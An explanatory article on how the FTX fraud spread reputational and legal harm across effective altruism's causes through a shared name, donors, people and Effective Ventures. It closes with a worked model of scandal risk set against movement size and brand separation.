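# Shared institutions and reputational risk across causes after the FTX collapse

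## What did the causes share before FTX collapsed?

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement, and a set of ideas, about using evidence and reasoning to do the most good. Its members work on or give money to several causes, which are broad problems such as global health, farm animal welfare and AI safety (the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing catastrophic harm). The movement took shape in Oxford from about 2009 and grew steadily until 2022. In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder was the movement's most famous donor, collapsed in a fraud. The damage spread through things the causes already shared, and it reached charities that had nothing to do with cryptocurrency.

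### Why malaria, farm animals and AI ended up together

The Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can in 2009. Its members pledge at least 10% of their income to highly effective charities. Forlini (2026) writes in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that the founders wanted to treat giving as a calculation of which causes save the most lives, or do the most good, per dollar.

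Donors who want to help people alive today can save more lives for the same money in poor countries. According to the EA Forum's introduction *What is effective altruism?*, governments in places like the US and UK will typically spend over $1 million to save a life, while the cost is far lower in the poorest countries. GiveWell, which researches health and development projects, found that many aid programmes don't work but some do, including insecticide-treated bed nets. Giving What We Can's *What is effective altruism?* recommends the Against Malaria Foundation, which supplies such nets, and the Lead Exposure Elimination Project, which tries to change policy on lead in paint.

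The calculation can also include animals and people not yet born. Farmers raise tens of billions of land animals a year, many of them in factory farms, and few donors pay attention, so a dollar spent helping these animals might prevent a great deal of suffering. Someone who gives weight to future generations may arrive at longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. That view can easily lead to concern about whatever could cut the future short, such as an engineered pandemic or an AI system that nobody can control. Forlini reports that many adherents went into AI safety because they believe advanced AI has a good chance of destroying humanity unless researchers find ways to keep it obedient to human instructions and values.

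An early essay for newcomers, also titled *What is effective altruism?*, gave one reason for working on global poverty, factory farming and the long-term future of life on Earth, the movement's main concerns at the time: in each case, the stakes were very high and there was room for a lot of progress. People who ranked the causes differently could still agree on how to compare them. They also valued cause neutrality, a willingness to change cause when the evidence changes, which gave them a practical reason to keep meeting people who had chosen other causes.

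Not everyone found the combination natural. In eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), the genetics researcher Nadav Brandes recalled finding it "a little bit off-putting" when AI became a major cause, though he later decided he had been wrong. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, told the same reporter that global health and development has for many years received much more money than AI.

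### The shared organisations of 2022

Shared infrastructure here means organisations and services that serve several causes at once. By 2022 effective altruism had a lot of it.

| Part | What it did | For which causes |
|---|---|---|
| EA Global | Conferences where people met collaborators, employers and funders | All |
| EA Forum | Online discussion, research posts, announcements of jobs and grants | All |
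| Student and local groups | Introduced newcomers to the ideas | All, with the choice left to the member |
| 80,000 Hours | Career research and advice | Several, including AI safety |
| Giving What We Can | The 10% pledge and advice on where to give | Several, with strong roots in global health |
| EA Funds | Pooled donations and regranted them | Separate funds for global health, animal welfare, the long-term future and the movement's own infrastructure |
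| Effective Ventures | Legal host for many of the organisations above | All, indirectly |

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) ran the conferences and the forum and supported the groups. Its services brought people into causes and also moved them between causes, so a student who joined because of malaria could end up planning to work on AI. For instance, *About EA*, a page by the University of Chicago student group UChicago EA, lists global health, AI safety, biosecurity, climate change and animal welfare as example causes and refers readers to 80,000 Hours for career advice.

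People used the forum for grantmaking as well as debate. When FTX's new grantmaking programme opened in February 2022, its staff announced it there and took applicants' questions in the public comments. University administrators asked in the same thread for the foundation's postal address and proof of its charitable status. Newcomers were already confusing the FTX Future Fund with the Long-Term Future Fund, a part of EA Funds, and forum users had to explain that the two had no direct affiliation.

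Effective Ventures is the least visible item in the table and needs the most explanation. In 2011 Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours wanted to incorporate, so their organisers created a single umbrella organisation to hold both, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) (Kaufman, 2022, *CEA Disambiguation*). Over time the umbrella also took on conferences, local groups and the forum, and the name "CEA" came to refer to both the legal shell and the community organisation inside it. People constantly confused the two. In September 2022, about two months before FTX failed, the shell took the name Effective Ventures and the community organisation kept the old one.

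The arrangement is a form of fiscal sponsorship. A host charity lends its legal status to projects that have their own leaders, budgets and brands. The host receives the donations, employs the staff and signs the contracts, and its trustees answer to the regulator for all of it. Effective Ventures did this through a British charity and an American one working together. The British charity's founding documents allowed its trustees to pursue any purpose that English law counts as charitable, according to the Charity Commission's *Charity Inquiry* (2024). The EA Forum's entry *Effective Ventures* lists CEA, 80,000 Hours, EA Funds and the Forethought Foundation among the sponsored projects. Effective Ventures also sponsored Giving What We Can and the Centre for the Governance of AI, an AI policy research group that did no movement-building.

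### Sam Bankman-Fried and the Future Fund

Sam Bankman-Fried was part of the effective altruism movement before he funded it. At 20 he set out to "earn to give", which means taking a well-paid job to donate the earnings. He worked as a trader, and in late 2017 he joined CEA as director of development, according to Wikipedia's *Centre for Effective Altruism*. He left soon afterwards for Alameda Research, his cryptocurrency trading firm, and then founded FTX. By 2022 he was "the face of EA", as eNCA put it, and the movement's organisations told his story with some pride.

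According to the EA Forum, Sam Bankman-Fried's philanthropy ran through the FTX Foundation, which was created in February 2021 and also had a climate programme. Its largest venture for the long-term causes was the Future Fund. In its launch announcement, the FTX Future Fund (2022) said it planned to distribute at least $100 million that year and could in principle deploy up to $1 billion. Its areas of interest included AI safety, catastrophic biological risk, economic growth, relations between great powers, and effective altruism itself, but not malaria or farm animals. When a reader asked why the fund had left out non-human sentience, the staff replied that they believed animals mattered morally, but wrote about humanity because they thought the human trajectory was the main thing they could influence.

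The fund gave money quickly, and by the middle of 2022 it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. AI received the most grants, 76, but only about $20 million. Biological risk and recovery from catastrophe received about $30 million. Effective altruism as an area in its own right received the most money, $34 million, so roughly a quarter of the total supported the movement the causes shared. The EA Forum's entry *Future Fund* gives a lower lifetime total of around $100 million; some of the approved money may never have been paid out.

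Bankman-Fried was the FTX Foundation's main funder, and three colleagues, Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh, also made major contributions. All three later pleaded guilty. They testified at Bankman-Fried's trial that only they and he, the same four people named as the foundation's backers, had known about the criminal fraud. Jason Halperin, the lawyer who led an investigation for Effective Ventures, pointed to this testimony in a comment on Effective Ventures' *EV updates*.

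FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. Its customers had lost about $8 billion, investors $1.7 billion and lenders $1.3 billion, according to the sentencing judge's figures in *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction* (Neumeister, 2026). Bankman-Fried had assured customers their money was safe while he transferred it to Alameda and spent it on property, political contributions and investments.

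A jury convicted Sam Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy in 2023, and Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison in 2024. A federal appeals court upheld the conviction on 12 June 2026, the same week he applied for a presidential pardon, according to ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case* (2026). In September 2026 he asked the US Supreme Court to review the case, including an $11 billion forfeiture order, according to Law360's *Bankman-Fried Asks Justices To Review His Fraud Conviction*.

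### Name, donor, legal entity, people

Most of these organisations were part of EA, but that explains rather little. They shared four different things, and an organisation could share one without the others.

The loosest tie among the causes was a common name. CEA, EA Global, the EA Forum and EA Funds had "effective altruism" or "EA" in their names. 80,000 Hours and Giving What We Can did not, but they identified openly with the movement. The Against Malaria Foundation is older than the movement and has its own name, but anyone who looked up who recommended it would quickly find the connection. The term began as part of the name of the 2011 umbrella organisation; before that, people spoke of "optimal philanthropy" or "rational altruism". It spread well beyond the charity that coined it, and nobody controlled its use. The movement has no leader or official spokesperson, so no one could expel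 Bankman-Fried or speak for everyone else in it when FTX collapsed.

Organisations that share a donor are financially linked even if they have nothing else in common, as might have been true of a university laboratory and an EA student group that both had Future Fund grants. Open Philanthropy, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, was an older shared donor than FTX and already funded work on global health, farm animals, pandemics and AI. Nash (2022) observed in *EA updates for April 2022* that Open Philanthropy had been the largest funder of EA-related projects in recent years, and that the Future Fund planned to give at a similar level. The long-term causes therefore seemed to be diversifying their funding in 2022, with two very large donors instead of one.

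80,000 Hours and Giving What We Can had separate staff and audiences, but they shared a legal entity, Effective Ventures, which tied them together in law regardless of anyone's opinion. A creditor or regulator with a question about either project had to address Effective Ventures, and a claim on Effective Ventures affected the entity that held every project's money. Effective Ventures later repaid its 2022 FTX money to the bankruptcy estate and began turning its projects into independent organisations.

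Of everything the causes shared, people were the hardest to separate. MacAskill had co-founded Giving What We Can and CEA, and he was on the Future Fund's team while serving as a trustee of Effective Ventures. Nick Beckstead ran the FTX Foundation and was also an Effective Ventures trustee. Protos' *Probe finds Effective Ventures charity acted ‘diligently’ after FTX collapse* reports that when FTX failed, Effective Ventures itself told the regulator that two of its trustees were the foundation's chief executive and an unpaid adviser to the Future Fund. Civil Society's *Regulator ends investigation into charity backed by failed crypto platform* (2024) reports that the regulator worried about perceived conflicts of interest but found no evidence of improper conduct by the trustees. The overlap extended beyond the leadership, because the Future Fund gave more than 100 people their own budgets,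 from $100,000 to a few million dollars, to recommend grants from. It chose them for their local knowledge and networks, so FTX's money went through existing friendships and professional ties.

### Correlated reputational risk

Reputational spillover is harm to the reputation of one organisation or cause from another's misconduct. Correlated reputational risk is the chance that one scandal damages many causes at once because they share a name, people, money or legal form.

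A malaria charity and an AI research group might each have a one-in-twenty chance of causing a serious scandal in any given year. If they have separate names and nothing else in common, both will be in trouble in the same year about once in 400 years. If they share a name and the public doesn't distinguish between them, a scandal at either one harms both, so both will be in trouble about once every ten years, even though neither has become less honest.

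Real organisations fall between those two cases, and damage to their reputation would hurt some more than others. One commenter on Effective Ventures' announcement singled out Giving What We Can as relatively sensitive to reputational risk because of its purpose and audience. It asks members of the public to donate a tenth of their income, and it shared a legal entity with projects whose work was more likely to damage a reputation.

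## How did one company's fraud reach so many charities?

The charities' shared donor, the Future Fund, failed first. Its team resigned in an open letter on Thursday 10 November 2022, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy. Fortune (2022) reported that they were "devastated" that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its grant commitments. They also wrote that they had fundamental questions about the legitimacy of the business that had been financing the fund.

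Grantees would now probably never receive the money the fund had promised, and they might have to return money it had already paid.

### Reclaimed grants

When a company goes bankrupt, its remaining assets pass into an estate, whose managers try to recover as much as they can for the people the company owed. US law lets them reclaim many gifts the company made in the years before it failed, because the company got nothing of value in return. A charity that accepted a gift in good faith can still have to repay it, even after spending the money.

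FTX and its affiliates had made more than 1,200 charitable donations. The bankruptcy court appointed an independent examiner, and the forum post *FTX Examiner Report* gives the examiner's account of how the estate's lawyers tried to recover these gifts. The lawyers pursued the largest first and concluded that the smallest would cost more to recover than they were worth. They collected about $70 million without suing anyone.

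People with small grants mostly had to wait, unsure what would happen. One of them wrote in *FTX, Golden Geese, and the Widow’s Mite* that they had received $33,000 and still had about $6,000 of it after the legal duty to return it lapsed in 2024. The grantee decided that the money came from theft and should go to the victims or to another charity.

For larger grantees, a lot depended on whether they had already spent the money. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research group, had received $1.25 million from the FTX Foundation earlier in 2022. In *Funding from FTX* (2022), ARC said the money belonged morally, if not legally, to FTX's customers or creditors, and promised to set it aside. ARC called the decision particularly straightforward because it hadn't spent most of the grant and other supporters were happy to fill the gap. By 2024 it had returned the money, less legal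 and administrative expenses.

Lightcone Infrastructure fared much worse. It runs LessWrong, an online forum where a lot of AI safety discussion takes place, and it received about $4 million in FTX grants during 2022. It had spent almost all of that on offices and websites by the time FTX collapsed. Oliver Habryka, who heads Lightcone, wrote on the EA Forum that Lightcone offered the estate about $700,000 of the roughly $900,000 it had left. He said the estate refused without making a counter-offer, and then sued. Its complaint also covered a $1 million deposit that FTX had put down for Lightcone on a property purchase. The deposit was due back almost exactly when FTX went bankrupt, and it was still with the title company.

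Lightcone eventually settled for $1.7 million, somewhat under half of its grants, and spent another 15% of what it had received on legal fees, as Habryka (2024) recounts in *The Lightcone is nothing without its people*. It didn't have $1.7 million, so Jaan Tallinn, a large donor to AI safety, and a fund connected to him advanced the money. Tallinn planned to withhold half of his future donations to Lightcone until he had withheld $1.29 million. In effect, money that might have paid for new AI safety work went to FTX's creditors.

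Habryka thinks bankruptcy law is "kind of broken" for charities, and he points out that some judges have called for changes even while ruling against charities. Congress gave charities some protection in 1998, but it covers only gifts from individuals, not companies, and it doesn't apply when the donor meant to defraud creditors. Another forum user was less sympathetic, arguing that the charity at least got some of its work done, while the victims got nothing from the donation. If the law only reached back a few months, a failing company would have a reason to give its money to charities once it knew it was going under. This seems a good argument for the current law, but that law makes it riskier for an honest charity to spend a grant quickly than to leave the money in the bank.

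### One host, one set of liabilities

Lightcone operated as a project inside another charity, the Center for Applied Rationality. According to Habryka, the estate sent its letters to the center and did not distinguish the center from the projects it hosted. Effective Ventures had the same problem on a larger scale, with around a dozen projects and a combined budget of over $100 million.

Suppose a malaria fundraiser and an AI research group are both projects of one host charity, and FTX gives a grant for the AI group alone. When FTX fails, its estate makes a claim against the host, which received the money. If the AI group has spent the grant, the host has to find the money elsewhere. The regulator questions the host's trustees, who are also the malaria fundraiser's trustees. The host's lawyers tell all its staff, including people who have never dealt with FTX, to be careful what they say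 in public.

Zachary Robinson became chief executive of the US half of Effective Ventures in January 2023. In *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures*, Robinson (2024) describes an episode he calls embarrassing. In 2022, some projects hosted by Effective Ventures spent money that the FTX Foundation had promised but hadn't yet sent. The money never came, so they had in effect spent Effective Ventures' general funds, which nobody had committed to them. Effective Ventures had no clear process for a project that ran out of money, and no policy for a project whose risks or bad press threatened the others. It had one in-house lawyer, who had started in July 2022, and neither of its two charities had a chief executive until after the collapse.

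The two charities settled with the estate for a combined $26,786,503, equal to everything they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. The Charity Commission's report gives a repayment of $4,246,503 because the Commission regulates only the British charity, as a user on the EA Forum confirmed when Habryka asked about the mismatch. The American charity paid the remaining $22.54 million.

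The American settlement left out about $2.7 million that had arrived in 2018 and 2019. A forum user who had read the court papers thought the estate might have struggled to recover that money. The 2018 payments were more than four years old when FTX filed for bankruptcy, and it was less clear that Alameda had been insolvent when it made them. According to the same user, most of the American money was for CEA and Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors. Another $2.5 million was for the Atlas Fellowship, a programme for teenagers, and about $750,000 each was for the Long-Term Future Fund and Giving What We Can, the pledge organisation.

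Effective Ventures told donors that it had already secured the money for the settlement and wouldn't use new donations. It also said it wouldn't use gifts already made to particular projects, apart from the FTX money itself. Habryka guessed that Open Philanthropy was paying. If the assurance held, a project with no FTX grant lost little or no cash to the settlement itself, but its trustees had much less attention to give it. The boards met for an hour twice a week for many months, on top of their other work, and Robinson believes that each project would have benefited from more supervision than they could provide.

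The Charity Commission's inquiry also covered the whole British charity. The trustees reported FTX's bankruptcy to the Commission on 19 November 2022, and it opened a formal inquiry a month later. In *Regulator investigates charity linked to failed cryptocurrency platform*, the Commission said it saw no sign of wrongdoing by the trustees but saw potential risks to the charity's assets. By then the charity held £3.3 million and $300,000 from FTX and its affiliates. The trustees ring-fenced this money and obtained a defence against money laundering from the National Crime Agency. This defence protects a charity that has to handle funds it suspects are criminal.

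The inquiry ended in May 2024. The Charity Commission concluded that the trustees had acted "diligently and quickly" after the collapse, but it found weaknesses in how they had run the charity before then. The charity gave trustees no formal training on conflicts of interest and didn't require new trustees to declare them until October 2022, a month before FTX failed. It had financial policies but didn't follow them or review them regularly as its income grew.

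In February 2023, during the inquiry, the trustees reported a safeguarding incident that involved one of them and took place before that person joined the board. The incident had nothing to do with cryptocurrency, but the Commission examined it in the same inquiry, so every project in the British charity was now under an investigation that covered both matters.

Effective Ventures also hired a law firm, Mintz, to find out what its own people had known. Mintz conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed tens of thousands of messages and documents, and the legal fees for this and related work came to more than $750,000. It finished in September 2023 and found no evidence that any employee, project leader or trustee had been aware of the fraud. Effective Ventures published that conclusion but not the details, citing confidentiality and legal privilege, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.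 The testimony at Bankman-Fried's trial supports the conclusion, but people could have had good reasons to be wary of him without knowing about the fraud.

### What the leaders had heard

Bankman-Fried launched Alameda in the autumn of 2017 with Tara Mac Aulay, who had been chief executive of CEA. The firm recruited heavily from the movement and borrowed from its donors. Tallinn, who years later helped pay Lightcone's settlement, lent it $110 million in cryptocurrency.

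According to TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried*, four Alameda executives confronted Bankman-Fried in April 2018 and offered to buy him out if he resigned. In a planning document for the meeting, they accused him of gross negligence, misreporting numbers and failing to tell investors about poor results. He refused, and the four resigned, along with roughly half of Alameda's 30 employees.

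Around that time and in the months afterwards, Mac Aulay and others took their concerns to MacAskill, Beckstead and Holden Karnofsky, who later became co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy. At least three people warned MacAskill personally in 2018 and 2019. In one email that TIME reviewed, someone complained that he had dismissed the worries as "rumor". MacAskill declined to answer TIME's detailed questions because the Mintz investigation was still going on.

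The concerns were known beyond those three. Semafor's *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried’s ethics in 2018* had already reported on the argument within days of the bankruptcy. Bankman-Fried was on CEA's board during that debate and left in 2019. CEA didn't explain why when TIME asked. MacAskill still supported him in 2022, when he offered to introduce Bankman-Fried to Elon Musk, who was then buying Twitter. Musk asked whether MacAskill vouched for him, and MacAskill replied, "Very much so!"

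None of the people who warned the leaders told TIME that they had reported a specific crime or foreseen a fraud on this scale. Prosecutors dated the fraud from 2019, after the dissenters had left. In a forum reply, *Some comments on the recent FTX TIME article*, a former Alameda employee similarly argued that people who quit before FTX existed couldn't have had first-hand knowledge of how it would later treat customers' deposits. Some leaders also distrusted Mac Aulay because of old disputes at CEA, which may have made her warnings easier to discount.

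Better checks on donors might not have caught the fraud. Effective Ventures now looks into the background of anyone likely to give more than $50,000, but Robinson thinks only a financial audit by experts would probably have uncovered the fraud at FTX.

All of this is a fair defence against the charge that the leaders should have seen the fraud coming. But it doesn't explain why they kept vouching for Bankman-Fried's character, which was what the warnings were about. They could have taken his money cautiously, kept his staff off their boards and declined to make him a public example. Robinson writes that Effective Ventures is now more willing to turn down donors because of their character.

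The overlapping roles probably made people less willing to report problems. One early Alameda employee told TIME that Bankman-Fried's standing in the movement, and his closeness to MacAskill, discouraged people from speaking out if they hoped to work at an effective altruist organisation. The same few people were also involved with both the funder and the recipients of large grants. Fortune (2022) found that about $15 million had gone to Longview, whose website listed both MacAskill and Beckstead as advisers. TIME put Longview's total at $17.9 million and counted about $33 million for organisations connected to MacAskill. The Charity Commission found no misconduct, but it did find that the two men's double roles had made it unclear which organisation they were acting for at a given time.

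### Why they said so little afterwards

In *A personal statement on FTX*, a Twitter thread he reposted on the forum in November 2022, MacAskill wrote that FTX's senior leaders had more likely than not used customers' deposits to bail out Alameda. He then said very little about the subject in public for more than a year.

In November and December 2022, Effective Ventures required its staff and trustees to get central approval for any public communication about FTX. It loosened the rule in late December, and from February 2023 they needed approval only to discuss Effective Ventures' own legal structure or its relationship with FTX, which many members most wanted to hear about. Its lawyers had warned repeatedly that public statements carried significant legal risk. The shared legal entity increased that risk, because a statement by CEA or MacAskill could have exposed every other project to a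 lawsuit. According to Robinson, this was largely why the charities were so cautious.

MacAskill's closeness to Bankman-Fried made him the person members of the effective altruism community most wanted to hear from, but it also gave him many legal reasons to keep quiet. In *Personal reflections on FTX*, he writes that his own lawyers were very opposed to his speaking. By March 2023 he felt ready anyway and had written a blog post, but Mintz objected that it could influence other witnesses, and he recalls the firm indicating that it might consider resigning if he published. Effective Ventures generally wanted to follow Mintz's view and couldn't share its legal advice with him, so he had trouble judging the risk. He recorded podcast interviews about FTX in March 2024.

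People still disagree about whether the silence was wise. One commenter on MacAskill's post, who had worked at a multinational for 20 years, agreed with the legal advice. The commenter argued that the public would take an apology as an admission of guilt, so the movement should present itself as another victim of Bankman-Fried. Another commenter replied that few outsiders would believe this without evidence. Companies that keep quiet in a crisis also tend to remove everyone close to the scandal immediately, and the movement hadn't done that.

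A third argument concerned the lawyers, whose job is to protect a client from lawsuits and who may give little weight to how silence affects the people around the client. Robinson reports that when his team pressed the outside lawyers for their reasoning, the advice often turned out to be broader than necessary. Habryka's lawyers had told him not to answer the FTX estate, and he came to think that advice was a mistake. Robinson remains very unsure whether a strict policy was wrong overall, though he accepts that it contributed to a loss of trust in the movement's leaders. Lightcone's experience showed that the threat of litigation was real. Leaving the policy largely unexplained for so long was probably harder to defend than the policy itself, and Robinson agrees that Effective Ventures should have been clearer about it in public.

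### One label in the press

Few members of the public had heard of Effective Ventures, and fewer would have known who sat on its boards. They had the name. Within three days of the bankruptcy, Fortune was presenting the collapse as a threat to effective altruism and its billions in philanthropy. TIME wrote about "effective altruist leaders" and the movement's "brain trust", and reported that the Future Fund had given more than $160 million to "effective altruist causes". (The EA Forum's figure is much lower.)

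The fund had no programme for malaria or farm animals, but the phrase "effective altruist causes" did not show that, so a reader could reasonably have believed that stolen deposits had paid for bed nets.

The reporters' phrase "effective altruist leaders" was a fair description of who had supported Bankman-Fried. FTX used the movement's language in its advertisements, and in one of them Bankman-Fried said he was in crypto "to make the biggest global impact for good". The movement's best-known philosopher had called himself "remarkably aligned" with Bankman-Fried on the 80,000 Hours podcast. But the phrase was much less useful for identifying which charities had any connection to him.

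### Money without the name, and the name without money

Stanford University took money from FTX but was not identified with the movement. It received about $5.5 million from FTX-related entities between November 2021 and May 2022, largely for work on pandemics, according to Fortune (2023). Both of Bankman-Fried's parents had also taught at its law school. In September 2023 the estate sued the parents and cited the gifts in its complaint. Stanford said it had been talking to the estate's lawyers and would return all the money. Like ARC, Stanford owed a known amount that it could afford to repay.

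It's harder to find a prominent organisation that used the effective altruism name but had no FTX money, because CEA and EA Funds both had some. The closest example would be a student effective altruism group that had never applied for a grant and had no legal tie to Effective Ventures. The estate would have had no claim on it, the Charity Commission would have had no reason to question it, and no lawyers would have told its members to keep quiet. It would still have had to recruit students under a name they had just seen in stories about a fraud, and it could not have resolved that problem by paying anyone.

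There is a little evidence on how much the effective altruism name mattered by itself. Habryka reports that the collapse reduced traffic and activity at practically everything close to effective altruism, but that LessWrong seems to have suffered much less than 80,000 Hours and the EA Forum, which people associate more closely with the movement. Lightcone, which runs LessWrong, had taken millions from FTX and was facing a lawsuit over it, so LessWrong should have done badly if FTX money had put readers off. But this is only his impression, and LessWrong also got a large boost in 2023 from the launch of ChatGPT, which brought in readers curious about AI who may never have heard of Lightcone's grants.

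## When does a shared name raise the risk for everyone?

If Habryka is right that LessWrong lost fewer readers than the EA Forum, the effective altruism name itself did some harm, apart from any FTX money. But a shared name also helps a movement recruit and organise, so the harm doesn't prove that sharing it was a mistake. Weighing the harm against the benefits requires rough estimates of how often scandals happen, how much damage each one does, and how much of the blame reaches people who had no part in it.

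### Exposure and failing together

A shared name exposes each cause to scandals that start in other causes, so each cause has bad years more often. It also makes the bad years coincide.

Suppose four causes, such as global health, farm animal welfare, pandemic prevention and AI safety, each have a 5% chance of falling into disgrace in a given year. If nothing connects them, the chance that all four fall in the same year is 0.05^4, or 1 in 160,000. Now suppose the only possible source of disgrace is a large donor they all share, who has a 5% chance of being exposed as a fraud in a given year. Each cause's own risk is still 5%, but the chance that all four fall together is now also 5%, which is 8,000 times as high as before.

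The average damage hasn't changed. But if only AI safety is in trouble, organizations working on other causes can lend it staff, vouch for it or hire people who need jobs, whereas if a shared donor fails, they all need that help at once.

Exposure to each other's scandals raises the average risk, as it did for the malaria charity and the AI research group that shared a name. If the public blames all four causes for a scandal in any of them, each cause's chance of a bad year rises from 5% to about 18.5% (1 − 0.95^4).

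When FTX collapsed, AI safety and pandemic research suffered mainly from the failure of a shared donor, while malaria and farm animal charities suffered mostly from exposure through the shared name and Effective Ventures.

### A formula for the size of a movement

In July 2023 two writers posted a simple model on the EA Forum. They wanted to know whether the risk of scandal gave effective altruism a reason to stop growing. In their formula, the value a group produces in a year is

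N × U × log N × K^f(N)

- N is the number of people in the group.
- U is the value an average member adds in a year without scandals. It counts only the difference the group makes, so a would-be doctor who moves into pandemic preparedness counts for the gap between the two careers.
- log N is the benefit of coordination, such as having more readers for a forum post or more people to hire from. The writers chose a logarithm, semi-arbitrarily, because they thought this benefit was real but grew slowly.
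- f(N) is the number of scandals to expect in a year in a group of N people.
- K is a number between 0 and 1, the share of their effectiveness that members keep after one scandal. If K is 0.8, one scandal costs everybody a fifth of the year's value, and two scandals leave them with 64%.

A scandal here means wrongdoing that becomes prominent. The paper assumes that members of any group do wrong at roughly the same rate as everyone else, so a bigger group has more scandals, and each one harms more people. A bigger group also does more good, so growth helps if the good rises faster than the harm from scandals.

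One guess is that the number of scandals grows more slowly than a group's membership, because outsiders mostly notice wrongdoing by prominent members, and a group that doubles in size probably doesn't double its number of prominent people. A university, for example, suffers more when a famous professor commits sexual misconduct than when an unknown employee does.

They concluded that effective altruism was probably still smaller than its ideal size. They could think of very few scandals that had cut members' effectiveness by more than 5%. FTX was probably one, but they doubted that even TIME's article on sexual harassment in the movement had driven away one member in twenty. Effective altruism had accumulated perhaps 10,000 to 20,000 person-years of membership, which suggested one serious scandal a year for every 10,000 to 20,000 members. They could get the result that the movement was already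 too large only by using numbers they found absurd.

This conclusion depends heavily on K. If scandals rise in proportion to membership, with one a year per 10,000 people, and each reduces everyone's effectiveness by 5%, value peaks at about 211,000 members. But 5% was only the writers' threshold for counting a scandal as serious, and FTX may have done much more damage. If equally rare scandals each halve everyone's effectiveness, the peak drops to about 16,000. The writers warned that the model was very sensitive to its inputs and that they expected it to contain errors.

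It did contain one. The post included a sketch of a proof that growth is always good if scandals rise no faster than the logarithm of membership. To test this, let f(N) = c ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm and c is a constant that measures how scandal-prone the group is. The formula then becomes

U × N^(1 − c|ln K|) × ln N

If c|ln K| is at most 1, value keeps rising as the group grows, which matches the paper's claim. If it is more than 1, the exponent of N is negative and the resulting decline eventually outweighs the growth of ln N, so value peaks and then falls. With K = 0.5 and c = 2, the peak comes at about 13 members. Mathematicians usually ignore constants when they compare growth rates like this, but here the constant is in the exponent, so it determines whether value eventually falls.

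The mistake has little practical effect on effective altruism, since those numbers would give a group of 13 people about five scandals a year. The writers' weaker guess, that scandals rise more slowly than membership, matters more because it doesn't rule out a size beyond which growth is harmful. For example, the formula still gives such a size if scandals rise with the square root of membership.

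Commenters mostly disputed the benefits of growth. One guessed that ten times as many people or as much money would produce only about three times the impact, because people take the best opportunities first. The first hundred members can write the founding books and draw attention to AI safety, while a later member might be the fiftieth person working on it. A commenter who had worked at 80,000 Hours recalled often assuming there that three times the input gave twice the output. Large groups also find it harder to agree.

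One of the writers found the threefold figure surprisingly low. In their hiring example, only one person in 10,000 has the skill an employer needs, so doubling the pool almost doubles the chance of finding someone. Another commenter replied that the biggest causes can often hire from outside the movement, and thought that an organisation's own name mattered more than the effective altruism name for influencing policy or attracting talent.

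The objection about diminishing returns seems right, and it makes a large difference. With one scandal a year per 5,000 people and K = 0.8, the original formula peaks at about 24,600 members. If tenfold growth gives only threefold benefits, the peak falls to about 10,700. But the objectors didn't think effective altruism should shrink. One still guessed that growth was good on balance, but found two other arguments more persuasive: that the movement should improve its conduct and communications before growing quickly again, and that growing some other movement might be a higher priority.

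### One brand or four

The Forum model covers one group under one name. The formula can also compare one name with several if it includes a measure of how much blame spreads from one name to another. The calculation below makes that extension, which is not in the post.

Suppose 10,000 people share a single name, with one scandal a year for every 5,000 people, K = 0.8 and U = 1. They can expect two scandals a year, and everyone keeps 64% of their effectiveness. The total value is 10,000 × ln 10,000 × 0.64, or about 58,900 units.

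If they are instead divided into four groups of 2,500, each with its own name, they lose some coordination, because ln 2,500 is about 7.8 and ln 10,000 is about 9.2. Without scandals, that would reduce their value by 15%. But each group can now expect only half a scandal a year, so its members keep 89% of their effectiveness. The four groups together produce about 70,000 units, 19% more than the single brand.

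That assumes a scandal in one group does no harm at all to the other three. If other groups' scandals count partly against one's own, the gain shrinks:

| Share of other groups' scandals that counts against one's own | Total value of four brands | Compared with one brand (58,900) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70,000 | 19% more |
| 25% | 64,400 | 9% more |
| 50% | 59,200 | Almost equal |
| 75% | 54,400 | 8% less |
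| 100% | 50,100 | 15% less |

The gain vanishes at about 51%. Beyond that point the groups have given up coordination for protection they aren't getting.

These inputs are fairly pessimistic, since they assume two scandals a year that each reduce everyone's effectiveness by a fifth. With one scandal a year per 10,000 people and a 5% reduction, a single brand produces about 87,500 units and four completely separate brands produce about 77,200. A movement with rare, mild scandals should therefore keep one name, even if separate names would protect it perfectly. With K at 0.8, separate brands start to produce more than a single brand at roughly one scandal a year among the 10,000 people.

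The formula also uses the average number of scandals for every year. If scandals instead occur at random, with none in some years and several in others, the break-even share falls from 51% to about 46%.

Both versions add up the value of the groups, so neither gives extra weight to the groups failing together. With random scandals, though, the chance that all 10,000 people see a scandal under their own name in a given year is about 86% with one brand and 2.4% with four. A donor who badly wants some part of the movement to be in good standing at all times would have a reason to separate the brands even if the average value were the same.

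### How much blame crosses between separate names?

Whether to separate depends on that share, which nobody has measured for the causes in effective altruism. The closest evidence comes from research on other groups.

*A Theory of Collective Reputations* (Tirole, 1996) models a group's reputation as an aggregate of its members' reputations. Outsiders rely on the group's record because they can see only part of what each member has done. If they could see none of it, members would gain nothing from behaving well.

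An earlier version, Tirole (1993), gives an example about corruption. Buyers give suppliers the most valuable work only if they trust them, and they sometimes find out that a supplier has cheated before. Then, for one period only, cheating becomes more profitable. Suppliers who cheat in that period have a stained record and little reason to be honest afterward. New suppliers have clean records, but buyers can't tell who is new, so they distrust them too. If the distrust lasts long enough, newcomers don't benefit from honesty either, so they cheat too. A single bad period can therefore leave the group permanently corrupt.

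That story probably doesn't fully apply to charities, since a student group is unlikely to take up fraud because people suspect it of fraud. But lasting suspicion is plausible, and the Forum model leaves it out by assuming that a scandal removes only one year's effectiveness. One commenter raised this problem, pointing out that anybody who started a group called the Spanish Inquisition today would still have trouble with the name.

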